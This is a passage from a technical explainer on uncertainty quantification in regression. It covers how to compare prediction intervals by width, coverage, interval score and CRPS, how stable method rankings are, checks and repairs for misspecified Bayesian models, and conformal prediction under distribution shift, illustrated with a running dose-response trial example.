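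The true posterior spread scored only 0.64 on the matched wines, whereas a classifier trained to tell red from white scored 0.95. A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty can therefore score poorly on a detection test. The matched comparison uses one pair of datasets and about 134 wines of each color, so the methods might rank differently on other data.

### Choosing a method

For a table with a few thousand rows, the benchmark results support using a Gaussian process with input-dependent noise. BART is a reasonable choice when the outcome jumps at thresholds, as long as nobody uses its intervals beyond the range of the data. A team with a trained network can add a last-layer Laplace approximation with little extra compute, and should consider retraining with capped weights if it can. An ensemble takes more compute but is the better choice when the main worry is unfamiliar combinations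 of familiar measurements. Evidential methods are hard to recommend for anyone who needs the split.

A simple check of each new case's distance from the training data is worth adding to any method, since it did as well as the best methods on the full set of red wines. The alarm for unfamiliar cases should use only the epistemic term. For a Laplace variant with capped weights, adding the noise term cut the red-wine score from 0.98 to 0.74.

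The rank correlation also depends on the number of draws. Wizgall and colleagues calculate that sampling error alone limits it to roughly 0.7 with 10 draws and 0.97 with 128. Extra draws take little compute with the Laplace approximation, and dropout needs one more pass through the network for each, but an ensemble requires training another network for each one. The benchmark's ensembles had ten members, so their size may have lowered their scores.

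The benchmark has limits that matter for safety. Its outcomes are synthetic, with bell-shaped noise, and real processes may not resemble any of its three priors. The neural networks that generated the true curves had a single layer of 50 units, and the tested networks had at most four blocks of layers. The results may therefore not hold for much larger models.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure the scale of the estimates, which affects interval widths. Suppose a method put the epistemic variance in the ten-patient trial at 0.04 for dose 5.5 and 1.06 for dose 20, a tenth of the correct values. It would rank the doses correctly, but its 95% prediction interval at dose 20 would contain only about 75% of patients' responses.

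## Comparing interval widths across models

A narrow prediction interval is more useful than a wide one, provided that outcomes fall inside it at the stated rate. An analyst who compares two models by interval width should therefore also compare their coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. The intervals should be for the same target, at the same probability level, and on the same cases, none of which were used to fit either model.

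In the ten-patient trial, ignoring these conditions can make the same model look better or worse. Its intervals are narrower for the mean response than for a new patient's response, and narrower at the 89% level than at the 95% level. The prediction interval at dose 5.5 is little more than half as wide as the one at dose 20, so a test on patients given mid-range doses would make the model look better than it is. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the same warning about weather forecasts, where a method can do well in one season because the weather is easier to predict then.

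Intervals of equal width can have very different coverage. Dustin and Clarke (2022), in *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance*, simulated data with 100 inputs, only five of which affected the outcome. They fitted five kinds of penalized regression, which shrinks coefficients toward zero. Three of the fits had predictive variances between 6.70 and 6.73, so their nominal 95% intervals were almost equally wide, but coverage was 94%, 43% and 25%. The other two had variances of about 1, with coverage of 98% and 12%.

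### Measuring width and coverage together

Suppose there are m held-out cases with outcomes yᵢ, and the model gives each an interval from lᵢ to uᵢ. The two basic measures are

coverage = (number of cases with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / m

mean width = (1/m) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

The interval score combines them. For a single case it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

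where α is 1 minus the level, and lower scores are better. At the 95% level, 2/α is 40. The prediction interval at dose 5.5 runs from 15.9 to 24.1 points, so a response of 22 scores 8.2, which is just the width. A response of 26 lies 1.9 points outside and scores about 84.

The factor 2/α makes the correct limits the best ones to report. For a 95% interval, raising the upper limit by a small amount d adds d to the width and reduces the penalty by 40d whenever the outcome lies above the limit. This lowers the expected score only while more than 2.5% of outcomes lie above the limit. The same reasoning applies to lowering the lower limit, so the equal-tailed interval has the lowest expected score.

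This makes the interval score unfair to highest-density intervals. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the equal-tailed 95% interval has an expected score of 4.68. The highest-density interval is narrower and has the same coverage, but its expected score is worse, at 5.00. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for the kinds of distribution that arise in practice, no scoring function makes the shortest interval the best one to report. A team ranking models by interval score should therefore use equal-tailed intervals for all of them.

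The interval score can differ between models whose intervals are equally wide. In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) simulated three forecasters whose 90% intervals were all 3.29 wide. The first centered its intervals on the true mean, the second centered them one unit away in a random direction, and the third centered them on the true mean with its sign reversed. Their coverage over 1,000 cases was 88%, 73% and 56%, and their average scores were 4.2, 6.6 and 14.6.

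The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole predictive distribution instead of one interval. If F(t) is the predicted probability of an outcome at or below t, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt = E|Y − y| − ½E|Y − Y′|

Here 1{t ≥ y} is 1 when t is at least y and 0 otherwise, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution. The second form is easy to estimate from simulated outcomes. It takes the average distance between the draws and the actual outcome and subtracts half the average distance between pairs of draws. The result is in the units of the outcome, and for a prediction that consists of a single value it equals the absolute error. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

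CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. At dose 5.5, a response of 22 scores 1.2 and a response of 26 scores 4.8. The second response is about four times as costly as the first under the CRPS, but ten times as costly under the 95% interval score.

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Improper scores can favor overconfident forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on forecasts of sea-level pressure made by running a weather model from five starting points. They multiplied the spread of the five runs by a factor and looked for the factor with the best score. Forecast errors were about 1.55 times as large as the original spread, so a sensible factor is well above 1. The CRPS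 was best at 1.62. One improper score was the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes within 1 millibar of the actual pressure. It was best at a factor of 0.02, which amounts to reporting almost no uncertainty.

A good interval score does not guarantee nominal coverage. In the same data, the 90% intervals scored best at a factor of 1.72 but reached 90% coverage only at 2.11. A team that looked only at the score would have missed that the best-scoring intervals were too narrow for their stated level.

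### A straight line against a quadratic

Suppose two analysts have the same ten patients. One fits the straight line, and the other adds a coefficient c for curvature:

average response = a + b(x − 5.5) + c[(x − 5.5)² − 8.25]

Subtracting 8.25, the average of (x − 5.5)² over the ten doses, keeps the estimate of c uncorrelated with the other two estimates. The squares of the bracketed term at the ten doses add up to 528, so under a flat prior the variance of c is 4/528. At dose 20 the bracketed term is 202, so uncertainty about c adds 202² × 4/528 ≈ 309 to the predictive variance. This raises the 95% half-width for a new patient from 7.5 points to 35.3.

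Because the noise is known, both analysts could have calculated their widths before the trial began, using only the doses, the noise and the form of the model. The line's interval at dose 20 is narrow because its analyst assumed that c is exactly zero, not because the ten responses showed that it is. An analyst with a prior for c of zero, give or take 0.05, would get a half-width of 18.7 at that dose from the same patients.

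Which model is better depends on the true response. The table gives results for a straight response and for one in which c is 0.1, averaged over repeated trials and new patients at dose 20.

| True response | Model | 95% half-width | Coverage | Expected interval score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Line | 7.5 | 95% | 18 | 2.2 |
| Straight | Quadratic | 35.3 | 95% | 84 | 10.2 |
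| Curved | Line | 7.5 | 0.04% | 523 | 18.0 |
| Curved | Quadratic | 35.3 | 95% | 84 | 10.2 |

If the response is straight, both models have correct coverage, and the straight-line model's narrower interval is an advantage. If the response is curved, the straight-line model's prediction is too low by 20.2 points on average, and nearly every patient falls outside its interval.

Data from the ten patients could not reliably show whether the response is curved. Within the tested range, a curvature of 0.1 shifts the average response by at most 1.2 points, less than the noise standard deviation of 2. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this curvature only about 21% of the time, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence that the line can safely be extended to dose 20.

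The comparison also depends on the choice of score. If the analyst thinks c is either 0 or 0.1, the quadratic has the lower expected 95% interval score once the probability of curvature exceeds about 13%, but it has the lower expected CRPS only once that probability exceeds about 50%. The interval score penalizes large misses much more heavily than the CRPS does, so it suits a clinic where a response far outside the interval could injure someone.

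### How complexity moves variance from noise to parameters

Adding coefficients lets a model fit more of the scatter, but each one adds parameter uncertainty. Under a flat prior, the average parameter variance over the ten tested doses is σ²k/10, where k is the number of coefficients, which gives 0.8 for the line and 1.2 for the quadratic. A polynomial with ten coefficients would pass through every data point, and its parameter variance at the tested doses would be 4, equal to the noise variance.

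When the noise variance is unknown, a model that is too simple overestimates it. If c is 0.1, the straight line's estimate averages 4.66 instead of 4, because it includes curvature that the line can't fit. Adding the quadratic term corrects the estimate, but at dose 20 the term adds hundreds of times more parameter variance than the excess noise variance it removes.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Complexity & Information Criteria* (2025), a course guide, describes the same pattern for splines, which are smooth curves built from joined polynomial pieces. The course fits splines with 1 to 30 degrees of freedom, a measure of their flexibility. With few degrees of freedom, the curve cannot follow the true shape, so the noise estimate is high. The credible interval for the mean is narrow and the prediction interval is wide. With 25, the curve follows the noise in the data, so the noise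 estimate is low but the coefficients are very uncertain. The prediction interval is wide again, and the credible interval takes up much of it. Of these splines, the one with 8 degrees of freedom had the highest posterior probability.

Two models can therefore have equally wide prediction intervals for opposite reasons, and only splitting the variance shows which source dominates in each.

### What an average width hides

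Mean width gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose the held-out set has 99 patients at dose 5.5 and one at dose 20. The average half-width is 4.1 points for the line and 4.7 for the quadratic, so the models look similar, although the quadratic's interval at dose 20 is almost five times as wide. If c is 0.1, the line's overall coverage is still 92%. The average interval score does separate the models, at 15.7 for the line and 11.1 for the quadratic, and a third of the line's score comes from the patient at dose 20. Without that patient, the scores would be 10.6 and 10.4, leaving almost no reason to prefer either model.

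Choosing the method with the smallest mean width can favor intervals that are too narrow when uncertainty is greatest. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a time series that is much harder to predict at some moments than at others, and compared three kinds of 95% interval. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The intervals based on the true distribution at each moment had a mean width of 4.00. A method that minimizes mean width for a given coverage reduced this to 3.79 by shrinking the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, since covering the outcome at those moments requires the widest intervals. The interval score correctly ranked the intervals based on the true distribution first. In a hospital or a vehicle, the narrower intervals would fail to warn people when predictions were least certain.

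*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu et al., 2026) shows that a method can reduce mean width without using any information. In its example, 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. One doctor, Alice, gives every patient an interval of 0 to 4 years. Another, Bob, gives a random three-quarters of patients an interval of 0 to 5 years and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both doctors' intervals have 60% coverage, but Bob's have a mean width of 3.75 years, compared with 4 for Alice's. However, Bob could give the same patient different answers on different days, and a quarter of his answers are worthless.

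The interval score shows the weakness of Bob's method. At the 60% level, each year outside the interval adds 5 to the score. For a patient who takes three years to recover, Alice scores 4, while Bob scores 5 or 15, depending on chance. Alice has the better expected score for every patient who takes more than about ten weeks to recover. Min and colleagues worry that methods with random steps could produce narrower intervals in a similar way without anyone noticing, so they recommend checking how much a case's interval changes when the method runs again.

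Coverage also doesn't measure how far outside the interval an outcome falls. Allen and colleagues compared eight methods for predicting how many comments a Facebook post would receive, using 90% intervals and 8,190 test posts. One neural network had the narrowest intervals, with a mean width of 1.11 and coverage of 90%. Another had a mean width of 1.57 and coverage of 89%. The first network had a worse average interval score, 6.17 against 4.34, although it was clearly better by the usual standard of width and coverage. Subtracting each network's mean width from its score and dividing by its number of misses shows that the first network's misses were, on average, about twice as far outside the interval.

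To find out why scores differ, Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score from giving every case the same interval, based on the overall spread of outcomes. Discrimination is how much the information in the model's intervals could improve that score, and miscalibration is the penalty for placing the limits of those intervals badly. On test scores from a study of Tennessee schools, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most of the eight methods, so using one fixed interval for every pupil would have scored better. The paper recommends at least 500 cases for this calculation and the school data had only 433, so the result is suggestive at best.

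### How stable the rankings are

Even a well-designed comparison can give a different winner on a different sample. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, using six methods on one synthetic and four real regression datasets. They trained each method on sets of 30 to 500 cases, with 50 random sets of each size, and kept the same test cases throughout. They fitted a Bayesian model to the scores to estimate which method was better on average. The table gives the probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than a deep ensemble.

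| Training cases | Synthetic | Building energy | Concrete strength | Kin8nm | Yacht hydrodynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 98% | 91% | 99% | 13% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% | 84% | over 99% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 94% | 83% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 200 | over 99% | 2% | 45% | over 99% | n/a |
| 500 | over 99% | n/a | 95% | over 99% | n/a |

On the synthetic data, the ensemble is almost certainly better with 30 training cases, and dropout is almost certainly better with 50. On the building data, dropout is better until the training set reaches 200 cases, at which point the ensemble becomes better. On the concrete data, 200 cases are not enough to show which is better. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which method will do better on a different small dataset.

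These probabilities apply to averages over many training sets, but most teams have only one. With 50 synthetic cases, dropout is almost certainly better on average, but Zhan and colleagues estimate that a single new experiment would show dropout ahead only 72% of the time.

The same experiment shows why interval widths should be compared together with coverage. These are the results for nominal 90% intervals on the synthetic data with 50 training cases, including the standard deviation of coverage across training sets.

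| Method | Mean width | Coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with a noise output | 0.00 | 0% | 0.1 points | 0.277 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.49 | 57% | 3.9 points | 0.202 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.57 | 58% | 4.6 points | 0.206 |
| Dropout | 0.65 | 69% | 4.7 points | 0.192 |
| Conformal prediction | 1.68 | 93% | 5.4 points | 0.240 |
| SWAG | 5.83 | 89% | 16.9 points | 1.287 |

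Bayes by Backprop learns a separate Gaussian for every network weight. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights the network passes through late in training. Conformal prediction sets interval widths from errors on held-out cases.

The single network has the narrowest intervals, and they contain none of the outcomes. Its noise estimate collapsed during training, which is an extreme form of the overfitting that the splines showed. SWAG has nearly the right coverage on average, but its intervals are about nine times as wide as dropout's. Its coverage also varies so much between training sets that it might look seriously overconfident on one and excessively cautious on the next. Dropout has the best CRPS, but its 90% intervals miss almost a third of outcomes, so a team that needs reliable limits could not use them without correction.

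CRPS and the interval score often rank methods differently. Zhan and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The median tau was about 0.58 with 30 training cases and 0.75 with 500. The line and the quadratic can also swap ranks depending on the score, so a team should choose its score before it sees the results.

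Some of the results for concrete may reflect an unrepresentative test set. Coverage of the conformal intervals fell from 93% with 50 training cases to 59% with 500. Coverage should stay close to its nominal level when the test cases resemble the training cases, so the two sets probably differed. The study also used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and larger ones may behave differently.

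Because the test cases were fixed, the standard deviations in the table reflect only changes in the training data. A limited number of test cases adds a separate error. If the cases are independent and the true coverage is p, the standard error of the observed coverage is

√[p(1 − p)/m]

At 95% coverage, the standard error of measured coverage is 2.2 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.7 with 1,000. With 100 cases, a model whose true coverage is 95% could easily have a measured coverage of 92% or 98%. For a particular group, the standard error depends on the number of test cases in that group. If only 20 of 1,000 test patients took a high dose, the standard error for their coverage is 4.9 points.

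## Checking whether the intervals hold and correcting them

A 95% credible interval need not have 95% coverage over repeated datasets. But if the true parameters vary from one study to the next as the prior describes, and the data come from the model, each study's interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Coverage averaged over the prior is then exactly 95%, whatever the sample size.

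Coverage at any one parameter value can be far from that average. For example, the overconfident analyst of the ten-patient trial expected a slope of 2, give or take 0.1. The analyst's 95% interval almost always contains the true slope if it is 2, but coverage falls to 63% if the true slope is 2.2 and to practically zero if it is 3.

In large samples the prior usually stops mattering, which is the content of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior approaches a bell curve centered at the maximum likelihood estimate, with the same variance that this estimate has across repeated datasets. A 95% credible interval then doubles as a 95% confidence interval. The main conditions are:

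- The model has the right form and a fixed, finite number of parameters.
- The likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters, and the data are informative about every combination of them.
- With enough data, a statistical test can distinguish the true parameters from any that are far away.
- The prior density is continuous and above zero around the true parameters.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit as the sample grows, but doesn't give the sample size needed for good agreement. With the overconfident prior and a true slope of 3, coverage is still only 42% with 100 patients at each dose and 89% with 1,000. Many machine-learning models have more parameters than observations. For these models, Melev and Kauermann (2025) conclude in *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* that the theorem is of limited use, "if not void".

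Prediction intervals can have good coverage even when parameter intervals do not. The prediction at dose 5.5 does not depend on the slope, so the overconfident analyst's prediction interval there is correct even when the interval for the slope almost never contains the true value of 3. A check on patients at mid-range doses would therefore miss the problem, although at dose 20 the same analyst's 95% prediction interval would contain fewer than one response in 1,000.

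### How a wrong model distorts the width

The posterior of a misspecified model narrows around the best-fitting parameter value, θ*. Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood of a single observation. Whether the interval has the right width depends on two quantities:

H = −E[ℓ″(θ*)]

J = Var[ℓ′(θ*)]

H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, and J is the variance of its slope from one observation to the next. Both the average and the variance are over the process that really produced the data. With several parameters, H and J are matrices.

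With n observations, the log posterior has a curvature of about nH, so the posterior variance is about H⁻¹/n. The variance of the maximum likelihood estimate across datasets also depends on J. This estimate is the point where the n slopes add up to zero. Near θ*, the average slope falls by H for each unit increase in θ, so the estimate misses θ* by about H⁻¹ times the average slope at θ*. That average has variance J/n, so the estimate has a variance of about H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich variance. The two variances agree if the model is right, because J then equals H, but they generally differ if it is wrong. More data does not reduce the relative difference, because both variances are proportional to 1/n.

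Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data*, give a one-parameter example. The data come from a logistic distribution with scale 4, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The analyst's model is also logistic and estimates the center, but it fixes the scale at 1. Here H is about 0.12 and J about 0.76, so the posterior standard deviation is only about 40% of what it should be. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval covers the true center about 56% of the time. It covered the center in 55% of 500 simulated datasets of 50 observations each.

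Estimating the scale would have prevented that error, but a model's intervals can still be wrong when its noise level is right on average. Suppose that a trial has 100 patients at each dose, and the noise variance is 1 at the inner doses (3 to 8) and 8.5 at the outer doses (1, 2, 9 and 10). The analyst assumes a variance of 4 at every dose, which is the correct average. The 95% interval for the line's height at dose 5.5 still has 95% coverage, but the one for the slope has only 86%, because the slope estimate depends mostly on the outer doses, where the noise is larger than assumed.

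### Checking a fitted model

A posterior predictive check tests whether the model could have produced data like those observed. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a new dataset at the same inputs, and repeats this many times. The analyst then chooses a statistic and compares its value in the real data with its values in the simulated datasets. In the trial with uneven noise, a good choice is the variance around the line at the outer doses divided by the variance at the inner doses. Nearly all the simulated datasets would give a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, while the real ratio would be around 8.5.

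The result depends on the choice of statistic. A check of the overall variance around the line would pass, because the model estimates that variance correctly. The check is also lenient, because the same data are used to fit and test the model. It gives no information about doses that nobody took.

Simulation-based calibration tests the software. It has four steps:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the prior.
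2. Simulate a dataset from the model with those parameters.
3. Fit the model to that dataset and collect the posterior draws.
4. Record the rank of the true parameter among the draws.

Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common, because credible intervals have exact coverage on average over the prior. Ranks that bunch in the middle mean the computed posterior is too wide, and ranks that pile up at both ends mean it is too narrow. The method can expose programming errors and poor approximations. One approximation worth checking is mean-field variational Bayes, a fast method that treats the parameters as independent of one another. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that it typically underestimates uncertainty.

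Simulation-based calibration cannot detect that the model is wrong, because every simulated dataset comes from the model. A straight-line model would pass even if real responses level off at dose 10. The method also needs a separate fit for every dataset and a prior that can be sampled, which rules out a flat one. Ranking only the parameters can miss errors too. The earlier mistake of drawing the intercept and slope independently leaves the distribution of each one correct, so both sets of ranks would look fine. But the ranks of the mean response at dose 5.5 would bunch in the middle, because the faulty draws nearly triple its standard deviation.

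Held-out coverage tests the model and the software together, against outcomes that played no part in the fit. For the trial with uneven noise, the results for a large number of new patients would be:

| Nominal level | All patients | Inner doses | Outer doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 82% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 74% |
| 95% | 93% | over 99.9% | 82% |

More than a quarter of patients on the outer doses fall outside their 90% intervals, but an analyst who checked only overall coverage at the 90% level would miss this. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) point out in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that no method can guarantee coverage at every input from a finite sample, so they report coverage in the worst subgroup instead. This check finds failures only in groups the analyst has defined, and checking many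 small groups produces false alarms because of the sampling errors described earlier.

The probability integral transform checks calibration at all interval levels at once. For each held-out case, the analyst computes the predicted probability of an outcome at or below the observed one. If the predictions are calibrated, the histogram of these values is flat between 0 and 1. A U shape means the predictive distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are off-center.

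Those readings of the histogram can mislead when the noise is uneven. A histogram with ten bars would have about 14% of patients in each of the two middle bars and 8% in each end bar. This hump makes the intervals look too wide, although the 95% intervals are slightly too narrow. A flat histogram is also weak evidence, because a model that ignored the dose and gave every patient the overall distribution of responses would produce one.

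### Repairing the parameter intervals

The most direct correction is to use a more flexible noise model. If the analyst lets the inner and outer doses have different noise levels, the 95% prediction intervals become about ±2.0 and ±5.7 points, and both have the right coverage. The line also becomes more precise because the noisier patients get less weight. However, the model needs extra parameters, which ten patients could not support, and the analyst has to know which feature of the noise to model. For example, a Student-t distribution would allow for outliers but would not let the noise level vary with dose.

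The sandwich correction changes the width of the intervals without changing the model. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, rescale the posterior draws around their center so that the covariance of the draws matches the sandwich variance. With one parameter, this means multiplying each draw's distance from the center by the ratio of the sandwich standard deviation to the posterior standard deviation, which is 1.31 for the slope.

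The analyst still needs an estimate of the sandwich variance. In *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Luo and Ji (2026) compute a corrected standard error from the posterior draws of a single fit. For each of the N observations, they calculate the covariance, across draws, between that observation's log-likelihood and the quantity of interest, then multiply it by N to approximate the observation's influence on the result. The corrected standard error is the standard deviation of these influences divided by √N.

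Luo and Ji tested the correction on the effect of one variable on another through a third, using data with heavy tails and uneven noise. The usual 95% intervals had coverage of 57% to 73%, and the corrected ones 88% to 94%. For the unstandardized effect, coverage of the usual intervals fell from 71% with 200 observations to 58% with 1,000. These figures somewhat overstate the performance of both methods because they measure coverage of the average estimate rather than the true effect, which leaves out bias. The corrected standard errors were also still 19% to 51% too small. The correction's main advantage is speed, since it took less than half a second, compared with two to three seconds for refitting the model to 100 resampled datasets.

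A sandwich correction doesn't move the center of the interval, which may be far from any quantity of interest if the model is badly wrong. It also doesn't correct the prediction interval for individual patients, which would still miss 18% of them at the outer doses.

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, so that each observation counts for less and the posterior widens. In the logistic example, η = H/J, or about 0.16, gives the right width. With several parameters, a single η is rarely enough because, as Tamano and Tomo note, it can match the whole covariance only if J is proportional to H. In the trial, the slope needs η = 0.58 and the height needs no tempering. With an informative prior, tempering also pulls the estimates toward that prior.

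A bagged posterior averages the posteriors from resampled data. The analyst resamples the original dataset with replacement, fits the model to the result, repeats the process, and pools the posterior draws. If each resample is as large as the original, the variance is approximately the posterior variance plus the sandwich variance, according to a result that Fan and colleagues cite from Huggins and Miller. Even when the model is right, the intervals are therefore 41% wider than necessary, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value more than 99% of the time. Larger resamples narrow the intervals. The main drawback is that every resample needs a separate fit, and Fan and colleagues reduce this computation by using variational approximations.

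The table applies each repair to the trial with uneven noise and 100 patients at each dose.

| Repair | Height: 95% half-width | Height: coverage | Slope: 95% half-width | Slope: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 95% | 0.043 | 86% |
| Richer noise model | 0.077 | 95% | 0.039 | 95% |
| Sandwich | 0.124 | 95% | 0.057 | 95% |
| Tempering, η = 0.58 | 0.163 | 99% | 0.057 | 95% |
| Bagging | 0.175 | 99% | 0.071 | 99% |

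The richer noise model is clearly best here, but only because the analyst guessed the noise pattern correctly. The sandwich estimator is better when the analyst suspects a problem but cannot identify it.

### Recalibrating predictions, and what a posterior means

For predictions, the analyst can correct the intervals without diagnosing why they fail. Melev and Kauermann set aside some cases after fitting the model and form prediction intervals between the q and 1 − q quantiles of each predictive distribution. They lower q, which widens every interval, until the share of held-out outcomes outside the intervals is no more than the target. Future predictions use the same q. In the trial with uneven noise, this would widen the 95% interval from ±3.92 to about ±4.47 points at every dose. Overall coverage would rise to 95%, but coverage at the outer doses would be only about 87%, because q is the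 same for all doses.

The method was tried on a simulated regression with 20 coefficients and 30 observations, plus 30 more for recalibration and 300 for testing. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prior had a standard deviation of about 1.4, and its center ranged from −10 to 10. The ordinary 90% prediction intervals never reached 90% coverage, and their coverage fell to about 50% when the prior was centered far from 0. The recalibrated intervals reached 90% for centers between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the required quantiles were too extreme to compute from draws.

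A second experiment left out one input that affected the outcome. When that input's coefficient was 1, recalibration restored the coverage. When it was 3, neither method reached 90% coverage, though recalibration came closer.

Melev and Kauermann draw a radical conclusion, which is that a posterior is a weighted ensemble of models and not automatically a measure of uncertainty. Their argument starts from a known equivalence. Bayes' rule gives the distribution over parameters that minimizes

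average loss + distance from the prior

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Nothing in this formula refers to coverage. On their view, a 95% interval means only that 95% of the ensemble's weight lies in a certain range, and analysts should judge a prior by the coverage it produces.

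The equivalence does not support so strong a conclusion. The same posterior also follows from conditioning a joint probability distribution on the data, and it keeps that meaning even if it can be derived another way. The simulations are better evidence, though mostly about bad priors. A prior centered at 10 is about seven of its own standard deviations from the typical coefficient. A prior centered at 0 is slightly wider than the distribution of the true coefficients, so in theory average coverage should be at least 90%. The shortfall there probably comes from chance, since the results are averages over only ten random seeds, or from numerical error.

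A Bayesian can reply that coherent belief and long-run coverage are different aims, because the posterior describes what someone with this prior should believe after seeing this dataset, not how the same method would perform on datasets that never occurred. Melev and Kauermann partly agree, crediting Bayesian statistics with "valid belief updating" and frequentist statistics with valid long-run behavior.

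The reply is sound, but it gives a patient little reassurance. Coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other, and the overconfident analyst's beliefs were. Someone who does not share the prior needs other evidence that the interval works before accepting it. Coverage is the obvious candidate, but it is not enough either, as the example of the doctor who gave random patients worthless intervals shows.

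### Conformal prediction

Melev and Kauermann leave open how far coverage of future cases can fall below coverage of the held-out ones. Conformal prediction settles this with a simple argument about ranks. The split version works with any model:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute its absolute prediction errors on the other m cases, the calibration set.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
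4. Add and subtract that error from each new prediction.

For a 95% interval with 99 calibration cases, the analyst uses the 95th smallest error. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. This holds whatever the noise or the form of the model. A bad model gets wide intervals, but they still have the stated coverage.

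A 95% conformal interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, more than the ten-patient trial could supply. The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over cases. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run coverage of intervals built from one calibration set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. Coverage within groups can differ by much more. In the trial with uneven noise, the conformal interval would have the same weakness at the outer doses as recalibration.

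A conformal interval also doesn't give the probability of crossing a safety limit. *SteelAgent* (2026), which predicts the properties of steel, notes this for the probability that a batch falls short of its minimum strength. It calculates that probability from the interval by assuming bell-shaped errors centered on the prediction, an assumption that conformal prediction avoids.

Standard conformal intervals need not widen where data are scarce. Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, address this by starting from a Bayesian model. Each posterior draw implies its own interval for the outcome at a given input, which reflects noise alone. They collect the lower limits from all the draws and take a low quantile, and do the same with the upper limits and a high quantile. The result is an envelope that widens where the draws disagree. A conformal step then moves both ends of the envelope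 by the same amount τ, chosen on calibration data. The width splits into three parts:

width = average width of the draws' own intervals + extra width of the envelope + 2τ

They interpret these as noise, epistemic uncertainty and a calibration adjustment. In the ten-patient trial at dose 5.5, with 95% intervals and a total of 5% of the limits trimmed across both sides, the noise part is 7.8 points and the epistemic part is 2.5. Their sum, 10.3, is too wide because the envelope in effect adds half-widths. If the calibration patients all took dose 5.5, the conformal step would remove about 2.1 points, leaving the correct width of 8.2. The calibration part can therefore be negative. At dose 20, the same adjustment would give 7.8 + 12.8 − 2.1 = 18.5 points, compared with 15.0 under the exact formula.

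The epistemic part still misses any error that all the draws share. A second version of CREDO partly compensates by trimming less when a case is far from its nearest neighbors in the training data.

Cabezas and colleagues found that both versions of CREDO reached their 90% target on 12 datasets. On the concrete data, the second version's intervals were on average 15% wider for outliers than for typical cases, while those from conformalized quantile regression, a standard method, were 17% narrower. But on data about electrical grids, CREDO's intervals were also slightly narrower for outliers, and on data from a power plant, its interval score was about 15% worse than the standard method's. The epistemic share of the width tended to be higher for outliers, with a clear separation on six of the 12 datasets.

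### When new cases differ from the old ones

The conformal guarantee no longer applies under distribution shift, because a new case from a different population is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. A Bayesian interval, such as the one at dose 20, can still be valid if the model is correct there.

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) gave early evidence that this matters in regression. It tested ten methods on image datasets where the training and test images differed. In one dataset, models trained to estimate the volume of a heart chamber from images of contracted hearts were tested on relaxed ones. The 90% intervals were well calibrated without shift, but under shift every method, including the conformal ones, became highly overconfident on many of the datasets. Rejecting unfamiliar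 images reduced the overconfidence, but not enough to make the intervals reliable.

Lawal and colleagues later got similarly discouraging results when they compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift. With no shift, the conformal methods' 95% intervals covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under a mild shift, with new cases skewed toward one end of the training range, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. Under a hard shift, such as concrete older than any in the training data or an engine fault absent from it, the 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Their rankings did not differ systematically, so choosing a better method would not have solved the problem.

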